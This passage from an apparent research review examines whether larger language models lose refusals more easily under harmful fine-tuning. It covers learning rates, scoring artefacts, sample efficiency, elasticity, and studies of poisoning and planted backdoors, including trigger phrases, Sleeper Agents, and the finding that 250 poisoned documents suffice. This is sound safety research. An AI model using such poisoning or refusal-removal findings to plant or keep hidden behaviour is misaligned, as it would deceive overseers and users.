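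Researchers who cannot train more models can divide the broad misalignment by the misalignment in the trained domain. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) did this on six artificial tasks. Misalignment spread further from tasks that the original model had learned well, and dividing weakened that pattern but did not remove it. This method assumes that the two kinds of misalignment grow in proportion, which the late start in the code runs contradicts.

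Plotting safety against task performance avoids that assumption. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for six ways of fine-tuning on harmless data. After 800,000 tokens (pieces of text) of school mathematics, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time against one version of Llama-3.1-8B and 9.3% of the time against another. But the slightly safer version solved only 60.0% of the problems, compared with 73.5% for the other.

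### Learning rates and LoRA rank

Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for every open model, and it may have suited some sizes better than others. Schreiber and Goldstein set a rate for each model using "established scaling heuristics", which they do not name. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), most experiments on fine-tuning and safety use a single run with fixed settings, and researchers have hardly explored the effect of the learning rate.

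Theoretical work suggests that a fixed learning rate affects larger models more. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) analyzes how much a LoRA step changes a layer's output. For a common LoRA setup, the change grows like the larger of η and η²n, where η is the learning rate and n is the layer's width. When η²n is the larger term, doubling the width doubles the change, so keeping the change constant requires dividing the learning rate by √2, or about 1.4.

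In practice, the best learning rate seems to vary little with model size. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tried a range of rates on nine models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that about 10⁻³ was best for LoRA at every size. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. Between their 1.7- and 32-billion-parameter models, width grows from 2,048 to 5,120, so the theory predicts a best rate only 1.6 times lower. The rates they tried were about three times apart, so they could have missed a difference that small.

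In their experiments, training at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³ became unstable mainly in the larger models, and Llama-3.1-8B failed to improve on its starting loss in 16 runs. Bowen and colleagues used a rate about 20 times lower than the best one O'Neill and colleagues found, but the comparison is rough because Bowen and colleagues also used smaller batches and made five passes through the data. If that rate was too low, some models were probably still learning when training ended, which is when differences in learning speed would matter most.

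Rules of thumb for the learning rate may also fail on new model families. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives a formula for the learning rate based on a model's width, fitted to 14 Llama and Qwen models. The two families needed different exponents, and the formula has none for DeepSeek, the family with the largest misalignment gap among the open models. Runs of under about 100 steps also seem to need higher learning rates than long runs.

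Plotting each model's loss on unseen examples against learning rate would show whether its rate was badly chosen. The solution is to tune the rate for each model separately, as *TamperBench* did, and then compare models at equal loss.

LoRA rank is probably a smaller problem. At the same rank, a small model gets a smaller adapter (the added matrices), so it could reach the adapter's capacity sooner and learn less, which would make larger models look more vulnerable. But Thinking Machines found that, with the usual scaling, models learn at the same speed early in training whatever the rank, and slow down only when the adapter reaches its capacity. Llama-3.1-8B has three million trainable parameters at rank 1, so it has about 96 million at rank 32, which should be plenty for 5,400 pieces of code. O'Neill and colleagues found that using rank 32 instead of 64 barely changed the loss for models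 of 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on a similar number of examples. Repeating a few runs at a higher rank would show whether rank limits how much the small models learn.

### Starting safety and harmfulness scores

Larger models often start out safer, so subtracting the starting score can create a size trend. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), larger Qwen2.5-Instruct models resisted prompt-based attacks better at every step up in size. Suppose a small model starts with a harmfulness score of 0.15, a large one starts at 0.05, and both end at 0.60. Subtracting the starting scores gives a learned harmfulness of 0.45 for the small model and 0.55 for the large one, even though both are now equally harmful. That difference is about two-thirds of what Bowen and colleagues' trend predicts for a tenfold increase in size.

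Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60, p = 0.002), and controlling for size left this correlation unchanged. Part of the correlation probably arises because a model with a low score has less to lose. However, initial alignment hardly predicted the gap between copies trained on insecure and secure code (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Well-aligned models therefore seem to lose more from fine-tuning in general, and insecure code seems to add about the same further damage regardless of initial alignment.

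A control copy trained on harmless data deals with most of this problem. Bowen and colleagues could measure each model's change from its score in the runs without harmful examples, instead of from its score before fine-tuning. They could also report final scores or include the starting score in the regression.

The StrongREJECT score itself can favor small models, as it did with the Qwen3 base models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula:

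score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. If two models each refuse 40% of requests, and the quality of their remaining answers averages 0.6 for one and 0.9 for the other, they score 0.36 and 0.54. This difference comes entirely from ability, and comparing only refusal rates would remove it. Canale notes that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability.

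Schreiber and Goldstein's sentence completions depend less on ability, but they don't measure refusals either. GPT-4o refused 98.1% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests after training on insecure code and 99.0% after training on secure code. A model can become broadly misaligned and still refuse nearly all harmful requests, so a size trend in emergent misalignment is weak evidence about how easily models stop refusing.

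### Counting parameters and separating post-training

Several of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each piece of text. They therefore have far fewer active parameters than total parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein used the total parameter count.

Neither the active nor the total parameter count is clearly the right measure of size for a mixture of experts. O'Neill and colleagues found that these models learned a new task about as well as ordinary models whose size was the geometric mean of the two counts (the square root of their product). A Qwen model with 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active, performed like an ordinary model with about 8.5 billion. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) studied how well simple classifiers could read truthfulness from a model's internal state. On this measure, two mixtures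 of experts matched ordinary models with sizes between their active and total counts, somewhat closer to the total.

The choice of how to count parameters affects the supposed threshold of 200 billion more than the overall trend. By the geometric mean, Qwen3-235B has an effective size of about 72 billion, almost the same as Llama-3.1-70B, whose average gap was larger. Across the 12 open models, the correlation between the gap and the logarithm of size, calculated from the table, is about 0.74 for total parameters, 0.74 for the geometric mean and 0.58 for active parameters. These figures don't exactly match the published 0.67, but they suggest that the trend holds under any reasonable way of counting. Researchers can check this by reporting the trend with each count.

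Differences in post-training also changed the apparent effect of size in *TamperBench*, and they are harder to correct for. Post-training was associated with a larger average gap in the DeepSeek models and a smaller one in the Llama models, by more than 1.5 points in each case. The gap was 3.74 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.82 for its base model, both with 671 billion parameters. Among the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, it was 1.53 for the base model and −0.02 for a later post-trained version.

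Comparing only base models would avoid the problem for emergent misalignment, but base models have no safety training to lose. To study refusals, researchers would need to take base models of several sizes from one family and give them all the same safety training until they refuse equally often, before fine-tuning them.

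## Testing whether larger models simply learn more from each example

If larger models lose their refusals faster only because they learn everything faster, they should also learn harmless lessons and safety lessons faster. A matched comparison cannot test this because it covers only one harmful lesson. In experiments so far, larger models have learned several harmless and safety-related lessons from fewer examples. But the advantage varies by lesson, and safety training is sometimes worse at removing planted bad behavior from larger models, which we would not expect from faster learning alone.

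### Sample efficiency in pretraining

The idea comes from research on pretraining. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models on web text, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models reached the same loss with fewer training steps and less data. After a short initial period, this formula fitted the loss of models of all sizes:

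L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.076 + (S_c / S)^0.76

N is the number of parameters, S is the number of training steps with large batches, and N_c and S_c are constants of about 8.8 × 10¹³ and 2,100. According to the formula, a model with 100 million parameters needs about 20,000 steps to reach a loss of 3.0, while one with a billion parameters needs about 4,000.

The second term does not depend on model size, so both models approach their own final loss at the same rate. The larger one reaches a loss of 3.0 sooner because its final loss is lower, about 2.4 instead of 2.8. Applying this result to refusals is risky because, after enough harmful training, small models comply with harmful requests about as often as large ones. A lower final loss may therefore give larger models no advantage in learning to comply.

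### Why size might help in fine-tuning

Pretraining gives a better reason to expect larger models to learn more from each fine-tuning example. A model that already represents the difference between a refusal and a helpful answer only has to learn which one to give. If larger models represent more such differences, or represent them more clearly, they need fewer examples.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared fine-tuned models with models of the same size trained from scratch. On a fixed dataset, models trained from scratch eventually stopped improving with size because they ran out of data, but pretrained models continued to improve. Pretraining in effect multiplies the fine-tuning data, and the paper measured this by calculating how much more data a model trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained one. When fine-tuning data was scarce,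 this amount followed a power law in model size and in the size of the fine-tuning dataset.

Larger models may also need to change in fewer ways. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured this by restricting fine-tuning to a small random set of directions:

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ is the pretrained model's parameters, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that turns z into a change to all the parameters. The researchers trained each model with many values of d and estimated a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest d that achieved 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, training only z has to reach 76.5%.

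The table gives their estimates for two families of early language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Each Large model has about three times as many parameters as its Base version.

| Model | Recognizing paraphrases (about 3,700 training examples) | Recognizing duplicate questions (about 363,000) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

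RoBERTa-Large could learn to recognize paraphrases by adjusting only 207 numbers, while the smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896. A few thousand examples can probably determine 207 numbers more reliably than 896, which would explain why larger models need less data. The count of numbers needed, called the intrinsic dimension, also fell steadily as Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model, and across a wider set of existing models it tended to be lower in the larger ones.

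This is weaker evidence about size than it looks, because the existing models also differed in their pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources to train one design at many sizes. The estimates also depend on the method. Those in the table come from a version that can adjust each layer's overall strength separately. Without that adjustment, BERT-Large needed more dimensions than BERT-Base for paraphrases (2,493 versus 1,861).

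These experiments also tested classification tasks, not the removal of refusals. A more relevant experiment would measure the intrinsic dimension of removing refusals and of making a harmless style change, in several sizes of one modern model family. If both dimensions fell at a similar rate as models got larger, that would support the sample-efficiency explanation. If only the dimension of removing refusals fell, larger models would have a weakness more specific to refusals.

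### What the explanation predicts

The strictest version of the explanation says that size helps equally with every lesson. If E is the number of examples a model needs to learn a lesson to a given standard, then

E = c × N^(−s)

where c depends on the difficulty of the lesson, and s, which measures how much size helps, is the same for every lesson. If s were 0.5, a model ten times larger would need about a third as many examples to learn to comply with harmful requests, to write in a new style, or to refuse again after fine-tuning had removed its refusals.

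Learning more from each example would not necessarily make larger models more vulnerable, because they would also have learned more from their original safety training. Suppose that each safety example raises the tendency to refuse by 1 unit in a small model and 2 units in a large one, and that each harmful example lowers it by the same amount. After 100 safety examples, the tendency has risen by 100 units in the small model and 200 in the large one. Either model then needs 100 harmful examples to undo its safety training, so there is no size trend.

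The trend appears only if safety training stops strengthening refusals at about the same level in every model. Suppose that level is 100 units, and each harmful example removes 1 unit in the small model and 2 in the large one. Undoing the safety training then takes 100 examples in the small model and 50 in the large one. Such a ceiling is plausible because once a model gives the target refusal with 99.9% probability, the loss is almost zero and further examples barely change the model.

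Researchers could check for a ceiling by measuring each model's odds of refusing before fine-tuning instead of just counting refusals. Two models could both refuse every test request even if one has odds of refusing of 100 to 1 and the other 10,000 to 1. If larger models start with much higher odds, their faster learning may not make them more vulnerable.

### Comparing harmful and harmless lessons

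Bowen and colleagues name sample efficiency as one possible explanation for their trend, but note that safety training may instead be easier to remove from larger models. They suggest testing whether the trend is stronger for harmful behavior than for benign behavior. A regression on both kinds of lesson could measure the difference:

L = α + γ + β log N + δ (H × log N)

L, α and γ have the same roles as in Bowen and colleagues' regression, with α and γ fitted separately for each lesson. H is 1 for harmful lessons and 0 for benign ones, so β is the benign slope and δ is the harmful slope minus the benign slope. If β is positive and δ is close to zero, faster learning in general is enough to explain the trend. If β is close to zero and δ is positive, larger models learn only the harmful lessons faster.

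Nobody seems to have published this test. It would need a benign lesson that overwrites a trained habit, as removing refusals does, but many benign lessons add a new skill. Chat models often answer in bulleted lists, so researchers could train them to write plain paragraphs instead. They could mix 100 such examples with 4,900 passages from books, as in the Harmful QA dataset. They should count only how often each model abandons bulleted lists, so that larger models don't score higher just because they write better.

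The test would also need more data than Bowen and colleagues had. Their Harmful QA slope had a standard error of 0.020. If the benign slope were equally uncertain and its errors were independent, the difference between the two slopes would have to be about 0.055 to be statistically significant, which is almost as large as the Harmful QA slope itself (0.063). Using the same models for both lessons should help, because some of the models' peculiarities would cancel out, but researchers would probably also need to repeat each run several times.

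The existing data allow a crude comparison between Sentiment Steering and Harmful QA. Sentiment Steering teaches hostility to a politician, which is undesirable but doesn't mainly depend on removing refusals. Its slope was 0.023 lower, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.026, so the two slopes may well be the same.

The reversed trend in the Gemma 2 series was at least as strong in Sentiment Steering as in Harmful QA, so whatever makes Gemma 2 different probably affects its learning in general and not only its refusals. This fits the idea that general learning speed determines vulnerability, but it also means that larger models don't always learn faster under a given training recipe.

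Other experiments show larger models learning more from training data that has little to do with refusals. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) trained three Gemma 3 models on answers that GPT-4.1 Mini had written to favor a public figure. There were 30 datasets of 10,000 examples, each favoring a different figure. The 27-billion-parameter model learned to favor a larger proportion of the figures than the 12- and 4-billion-parameter models did. This size trend involves a fairly harmless behavior, but the evidence comes from only three models in one family.

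Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, found a similar trend in one experiment and the opposite in another. They trained models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to treat the phrase "James Bond" as a sign of positive sentiment, using 100 poisoned examples. They then inserted the phrase into negative texts from 13 tasks the models had not trained on. The smallest model mislabeled about 40% of the texts as positive, and the two larger ones mislabeled nearly all. The larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate.

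Wan and colleagues connect this to the sample efficiency that Kaplan and colleagues found. However, they tested the models on new tasks, so the larger models may have generalized better from the poisoned examples rather than learned from them faster. Their training data also contained ordinary tasks, which the models learned before most of the poisoning took effect. After two passes through the data, a 3-billion-parameter model was within 4.5% of its final accuracy on normal text, but the poisoning worked only 21.4% of the time, compared with 92.8% after ten passes. As in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a model that learned the ordinary tasks faster would have had more training left for the unwanted behavior to develop.

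The other experiment was designed to make models fail at any task when the input contained the trigger phrase. The poisoned examples taught them to repeat the phrase instead of answering. On tasks the models had not been trained on, average scores fell by 36.9 points for the 770-million-parameter model but only 25.0 points for the 11-billion-parameter one.

The score may not have measured how well the models learned to repeat the phrase, which would weaken this apparent evidence against sample efficiency. Poisoned models often wrote a single character or ended their answer at once instead of repeating the phrase, so the larger model may just have been harder to break. Counting how often each model repeated the phrase would show which one had learned more.

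### Do larger models learn safety lessons faster?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* provides evidence on the safety side from adversarial training, in which researchers find inputs that fool a model and train it to answer them correctly. The models were classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the Pythia family and 0.5 to 7 billion in Qwen2.5. In each round, the researchers added 200 new attack inputs to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally resistant to attack.

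Larger models' advantage may come partly from starting out more resistant. When they were more resistant before adversarial training, they kept their lead but did not extend it. A model that starts closer to the target will reach it in fewer rounds even if it improves no faster. To separate the effect of a better starting point from that of faster learning, researchers would have to compare models that start at the same level of resistance, or measure how much each one improves per round.

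The same researchers suspect that efficient learning from safety training also explains why larger Qwen2.5 chat models better resist prompts designed to get around their refusals. If so, larger models' refusals may be more firmly established as well as more widely applied. That would make them harder to undo by fine-tuning, which would partly offset how quickly larger models learn harmful behavior.

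Canale measured more directly how many examples it takes to correct models of different sizes, using an analysis fixed in advance. The number of examples fell with model size N, roughly as N^(−1.05) for untruthful answers and N^(−0.52) for risky dispositions. A model ten times larger would need about one-eleventh as many examples to become truthful and about a third as many to lose a risky disposition. This is probably the best evidence that larger models learn safety lessons faster. However, the smallest model's results may exaggerate the trend, because only one of its six runs met the target without losing too much general ability.

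Canale's results also challenge the strict version of the explanation, in which size helps equally with every lesson. The 95% confidence intervals for the two exponents do not overlap, although the wider intervals that allow for multiple comparisons overlap slightly. If two safety lessons can differ this much, a difference between one harmful lesson and one benign lesson would be weak evidence about harmful lessons in general. Bowen and colleagues' proposed test would therefore need several lessons of each kind to show whether the slopes differ more between the two groups than within them.

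Learning from fewer examples doesn't reduce the total computation for safety training, because a model ten times larger needs about ten times as much computation per example. At Canale's rates, correcting untruthful answers would take about the same computation at any size, while correcting a risky disposition would take three times as much in the larger model. Adversarial training also took more total computation in larger models, even though it took fewer rounds.

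Learning more from each example matters when examples are scarcer than computing power. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier account of the adversarial training project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) point out that larger models have a large advantage when people have to write the attacks by hand, but caution that a smaller model might catch up if it received many more rounds of training for the same computing budget. A model that learns more from each example helps a company that has only a few hundred examples of dangerous requests, even if training is expensive, and helps an attacker who has only a few hundred harmful answers in the same way.

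### Why the number of poisoned documents stayed constant

The pretraining experiments by Anthropic and its partners are harder to reconcile with sample efficiency. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach this behavior and 100 were too few.

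If size helped as much as it did with Canale's risky dispositions, the largest model should have needed about a fifth as many documents as the smallest. The smallest needed between 100 and 250, so the largest should have needed between 20 and 50, but 100 were too few for the largest model.

Larger models may still learn more from each poisoned example, with clean data hiding the difference. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, and that text could have diluted the poison just enough to cancel out the larger model's faster learning. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to poison if additional clean data weakens the attack at least a little.

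Their other results make this unlikely. They also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. To cancel out the advantage that Canale's figures suggest, the fourfold increase in clean text from half to double would have had to roughly double the number of documents needed. In separate fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect.

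A better reply is that the poisoning task differs from learning to abandon refusals. Linking an unusual string to gibberish requires almost no understanding of language, so the features that larger models gain from pretraining may not help. The models also saw the poisoned data during pretraining, when many of those features were still forming. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that larger models learn everything from fewer examples, but they may still need fewer examples to learn to abandon refusals.

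The number of updates may matter too. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive updates to learn the attack. If that number is about the same at every size, larger models cannot learn the attack from much less data. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of data but did not compare sizes within a model family. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment in fine-tuning with models of several sizes and a fixed amount of clean data.

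### Planted behavior that survives safety training

The most serious challenge comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which planted the kind of year-dependent security flaw that Bowen and colleagues later used in Code Backdoor. As Bowen and colleagues note, safety training was less effective at removing the flaw from larger models. If larger models learned everything faster, safety training should have removed it from them more quickly.

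More recent results are mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted a harmful behavior during pretraining and then gave the models ordinary post-training with no harmful examples. In 32 tests of each prompt, the behavior appeared at least once for 13.1% of prompts in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 92.7% in a 4-billion-parameter model. In one of Canale's experiments, 4,096 safety examples removed a planted behavior from only one of five models, the one with 3 billion parameters. The behavior still appeared for most triggered prompts in the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models.

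*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found no such disadvantage for the larger model. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the rate of a planted behavior from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

Larger models may keep planted behavior longer because they learned it better. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, all three models saw the same amount of text and the same proportion of poisoned documents, so a model that learns more from each example would have learned the behavior better. The researchers could not easily measure how well each model had learned it before post-training, because the models had not yet learned the chat format needed to show it. They suggest that larger models are better at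 retaining a rare association, but they cannot tell from their data whether those models retained the behavior better or learned it better in the first place.

Even if two models show the planted behavior every time before safety training, one may have learned it much more firmly. This is another ceiling effect, because the measured rate stops at 100% even if a model keeps learning the behavior. Comparing the odds each model assigns to the planted response would show whether larger models start from the same point.

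Safety training may also fail to remove a planted behavior if the training prompts never contain its trigger, because the model is never directly trained to change its response to the trigger. A larger model may learn to behave well on the training prompts from fewer examples and still keep the planted behavior, because it distinguishes more sharply between prompts with and without the trigger. A smaller model may distinguish them less well, so that training on prompts without the trigger also removes the planted behavior.

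This reply makes it harder to explain why training on a few harmful answers removes refusals so broadly. If larger models always learned more specific lessons, they should keep refusing the kinds of request that were missing from the fine-tuning data. The two findings are compatible if a trigger marks a clear boundary and no such boundary separates different kinds of harmful request, but this is an additional assumption that doesn't follow from sample efficiency.

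An experiment could separate these possibilities by training models of several sizes from one family to show the same harmless behavior, such as ending every answer with a rhyme when the prompt contains a certain word. Researchers would train the models until all of them were equally likely to show the behavior, then try to remove it using two different sets of examples. Both sets would have normal answers, but only one would include prompts with the trigger word.

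If larger models are more sample-efficient, they should lose the behavior faster when the examples include the trigger. The prediction is unclear when the examples omit the trigger, because the result then depends on how broadly the models generalize. If larger models kept the behavior longer even when the examples directly contradicted it, faster learning could not explain how safety training and fine-tuning interact, and some other difference between large and small models would have to be involved.

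## Testing whether larger models revert more strongly to their pretraining

Larger models may retain behavior planted in pretraining longer because pretraining has a more lasting effect on them. If so, they should also revert more readily to their pretrained behavior when fine-tuning disturbs their safety training. Ji and colleagues call this tendency to revert "elasticity." They support it with a theorem about amounts of data and a set of experiments, but only the experiments address model size.

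### A theorem about amounts of data

A model that gives the next token probability p can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text better therefore makes it better at compressing that text.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor of three datasets at once: a huge pretraining set, a small alignment set, and an even smaller set that disturbs the model, such as a few harmful examples. They assume that the model gives each possible answer a probability equal to its average frequency in the three sets, weighted by their sizes. The theorem describes how the average cost of compressing the first two sets changes as the third one grows:

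change for the alignment set ≈ C × k × change for the pretraining set

Here k is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set, and C is a constant that depends on how unevenly probability is spread over the possible answers. If a model is pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and aligned on 10,000 safety examples of 300 tokens each, k is one million. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to two springs joined end to end, where a dataset's size corresponds to a spring's stiffness. The same force acts on both springs, so one that is a million times stiffer stretches a millionth as far.

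An example with only two possible answers, complying and refusing, shows where the ratio comes from. Suppose the pretraining set contains 10,000 answers to harmful requests, 10% of them refusals, and the alignment set contains 100 answers, all refusals, so k is 100. The model refuses with probability 1,100/10,100, or 10.89%. Adding 10 answers that comply lowers this to 1,100/10,110, or 10.88%. The average alignment answer then takes 0.00143 more bits to encode, and the average pretraining answer takes 0.0000142 fewer. The first change is 100 times as large as the second.

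The miniature model also shows three weaknesses. First, the theorem states that the loss rises on both datasets, which cannot be true for a very small disturbance. The model's probabilities already minimize the combined loss, so a very small disturbance that raises the loss on one dataset must lower it on the other. This error matters little to the general idea, because a disturbance that makes refusals less likely does bring the miniature model closer to its pretraining data.

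A more serious problem is that the theorem compares two losses, not how fast safety disappears. If the pretraining set doubles to 20,000 answers, the same 10 harmful answers raise the loss on an alignment answer by only 0.00072 bits, half as much as before. The formulas in Ji and colleagues' proof show the same pattern when k is large. More pretraining data dilutes the effect of the harmful answers along with everything else, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model with more pretraining to lose its safety training faster.

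The third weakness is that the miniature model doesn't capture the stages of real training. It refuses only 11% of harmful requests after its alignment training, because 100 answers have little influence among 10,000. Real models refuse nearly all harmful requests, so examples seen late in training must have far more influence than their share of the data would give them.

Model size plays only a small part in the theory. Ji and colleagues assume that a larger model can reproduce longer stretches of its training answers exactly, but the ratio in their theorem contains only the sizes of the datasets. They leave quantitative analysis of whether elasticity grows with the number of parameters to future work. They say their main theoretical limitation is the assumption that answer probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution.

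### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues first tested what they call resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior. They fine-tuned three base models and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected answers from each checkpoint, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forwards) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backwards). If models resist leaving their pretraining behavior, training backwards should be easier and give a lower training loss. The table shows the backward loss and then the forward loss between the first and third checkpoints.

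| Base model | Ordinary instructions | Truthful answers | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.1666, 0.2346 | 0.2011, 0.2542 | 0.2845, 0.2883 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.1835, 0.2345 | 0.1825, 0.2429 | 0.2464, 0.2606 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.2341, 0.2589 | 0.2393, 0.2898 | 0.2277, 0.2709 |

The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, including those between neighboring checkpoints. But an early checkpoint's answers may be easier for any model to predict. Measuring a third model's loss on both sets of answers would test this. There is also no sign that size matters, since Llama2-13B had a bigger gap between the two losses than Llama2-7B in only four of nine comparisons.

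The second set of experiments tests rebound, the model's return to its pretraining behavior. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and scored the safety of the models' replies. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Safety fell quickly at first and then slowly. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast decline to rebound, while the model is still far from its pretraining behavior, and the slow decline to resistance, once it is close.

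The final ranking is the most distinctive result because faster learning alone would not explain why a model with ten times as much safety training should end up less safe. However, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reports a similar experiment on other models, in which safety quickly returned to its starting level however long the safety training had lasted.

### What three model sizes can show

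To test the effect of size, Ji and colleagues repeated the rebound experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. As model size increased, the early fall became faster and the later one slower. They found the same pattern with increasing pretraining data when they compared checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model, trained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens.

The comparison covers only three model sizes. If size made no difference, the models would still fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The safety data and the film reviews both gave this order, but they came from the same three models, so any peculiarity of one model would affect both results. Ji and colleagues also found rebound in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but they did not include it in the size comparison.

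The shape of the curve doesn't distinguish elasticity from sample efficiency either. Suppose two models both start with a safety score of 100, and every 100 harmful examples remove half of the smaller model's remaining score and three-quarters of the larger model's. The smaller model's score falls by 50 points and then by 25, while the larger model's falls by 75 and then by about 19. The larger model's score falls faster at first and more slowly later, even though the models differ only in how quickly they learn.

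The TinyLlama result has the same ambiguity. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that the longer a model had been pretrained, the fewer ways it had to change to learn a new task, so longer pretraining may help a model learn both safe and harmful answers faster. Ji and colleagues also trained the Qwen models in the opposite order, on negative reviews first and positive ones second, and the larger models again changed back faster. Elasticity can explain this if the base models' reviews were somewhere between the two extremes, but it would also happen if larger models learned everything faster.

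If safety falls more slowly once it reaches the base model's own level, that would favor elasticity over sample efficiency, which gives no reason to expect a change at that point. Researchers could check this by choosing a behavior that the base model shows about half the time, training the model to show it 90% of the time, and then training it down to 10%. If elasticity is right, the rate should fall quickly from 90% to 50% and noticeably more slowly from 50% to 10%, and this difference should be larger in larger models.

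### Rebound without a pull from pretraining

Huang and colleagues derive a formula for rebound that contains the model's current probabilities but not the ones it had after pretraining. In the simplest case, where training on one answer doesn't affect the probabilities of others in any special way, the rebound term is

R = −s × Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) × Σ bⱼ²

where s is the probability of a safe answer. The aᵢ are the probabilities of the possible next tokens when the answer is going to be safe, and the bⱼ are the same for unsafe answers. A negative R pushes the model away from safe answers. Each sum is 1 if the model always uses the same token and small if it has many to choose from.

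A model might give safe answers 90% of the time and spread its unsafe answers evenly over ten openings. If it always begins its refusals with the same word, R is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it also spreads its refusals evenly over ten openings, R is only −0.08. Refusals that all begin with the same word should therefore be much easier to undo.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training base models on safety data with four levels of variety, from one fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on more uniform data lost safety faster, even when compared from equal safety scores, whether they were then fine-tuned on unsafe answers or ordinary instructions. This fits the finding in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that short, fixed refusals are part of the problem. Huang and colleagues describe their experiments as consistent with the formula but not a direct measurement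 of it, because they cannot measure its terms in a full-sized model.

They did not compare model sizes within a family, so their work does not show whether size matters. But it suggests another way size could matter. If larger models learn a fixed refusal more exactly, their refusals would be more uniform, and R would be more negative. Researchers could measure how varied each model's refusals are before fine-tuning and see whether this accounts for the size trend.

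### Do misaligned models resemble their base models?

If fine-tuning returns a model to its pretraining, the fine-tuned model should resemble the base model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the post-trained model, and a version that other researchers had made broadly misaligned by training it on insecure code. The post-trained model gave a low probability to a reply that answered a question about wishes with a wish to kill dangerous people. The base and misaligned models gave that reply much higher and very similar probabilities. Both also spread their probability over many next words, some of them menacing, while the post-trained model concentrated on words like "help".

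Giordani also compared the models' internal states. He subtracted the base model's average state from the post-trained model's, called the result the alignment direction, and measured how far each model's state lay along it. The misaligned model was close to the post-trained one in the early layers and moved towards the base model in deeper layers.

This measurement cannot show whether the misaligned model is close to the base model, because it ignores movement in any direction except along the line between the base and post-trained models. If the base model is at (0, 0), the post-trained model at (10, 0) and the misaligned model at (6, 8), the misaligned model has gone 40% of the way back to base along that line. But its distance from the base model is 10, the same as before the fine-tuning. Losing safety training and learning something new would therefore both look like a return to the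 base model.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by measuring how much a fine-tuned model's output probabilities differ from those of both the base model and the original post-trained model. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen either from those that would change the model's parameters the most or from those that would change them a medium amount. The table gives the differences as KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

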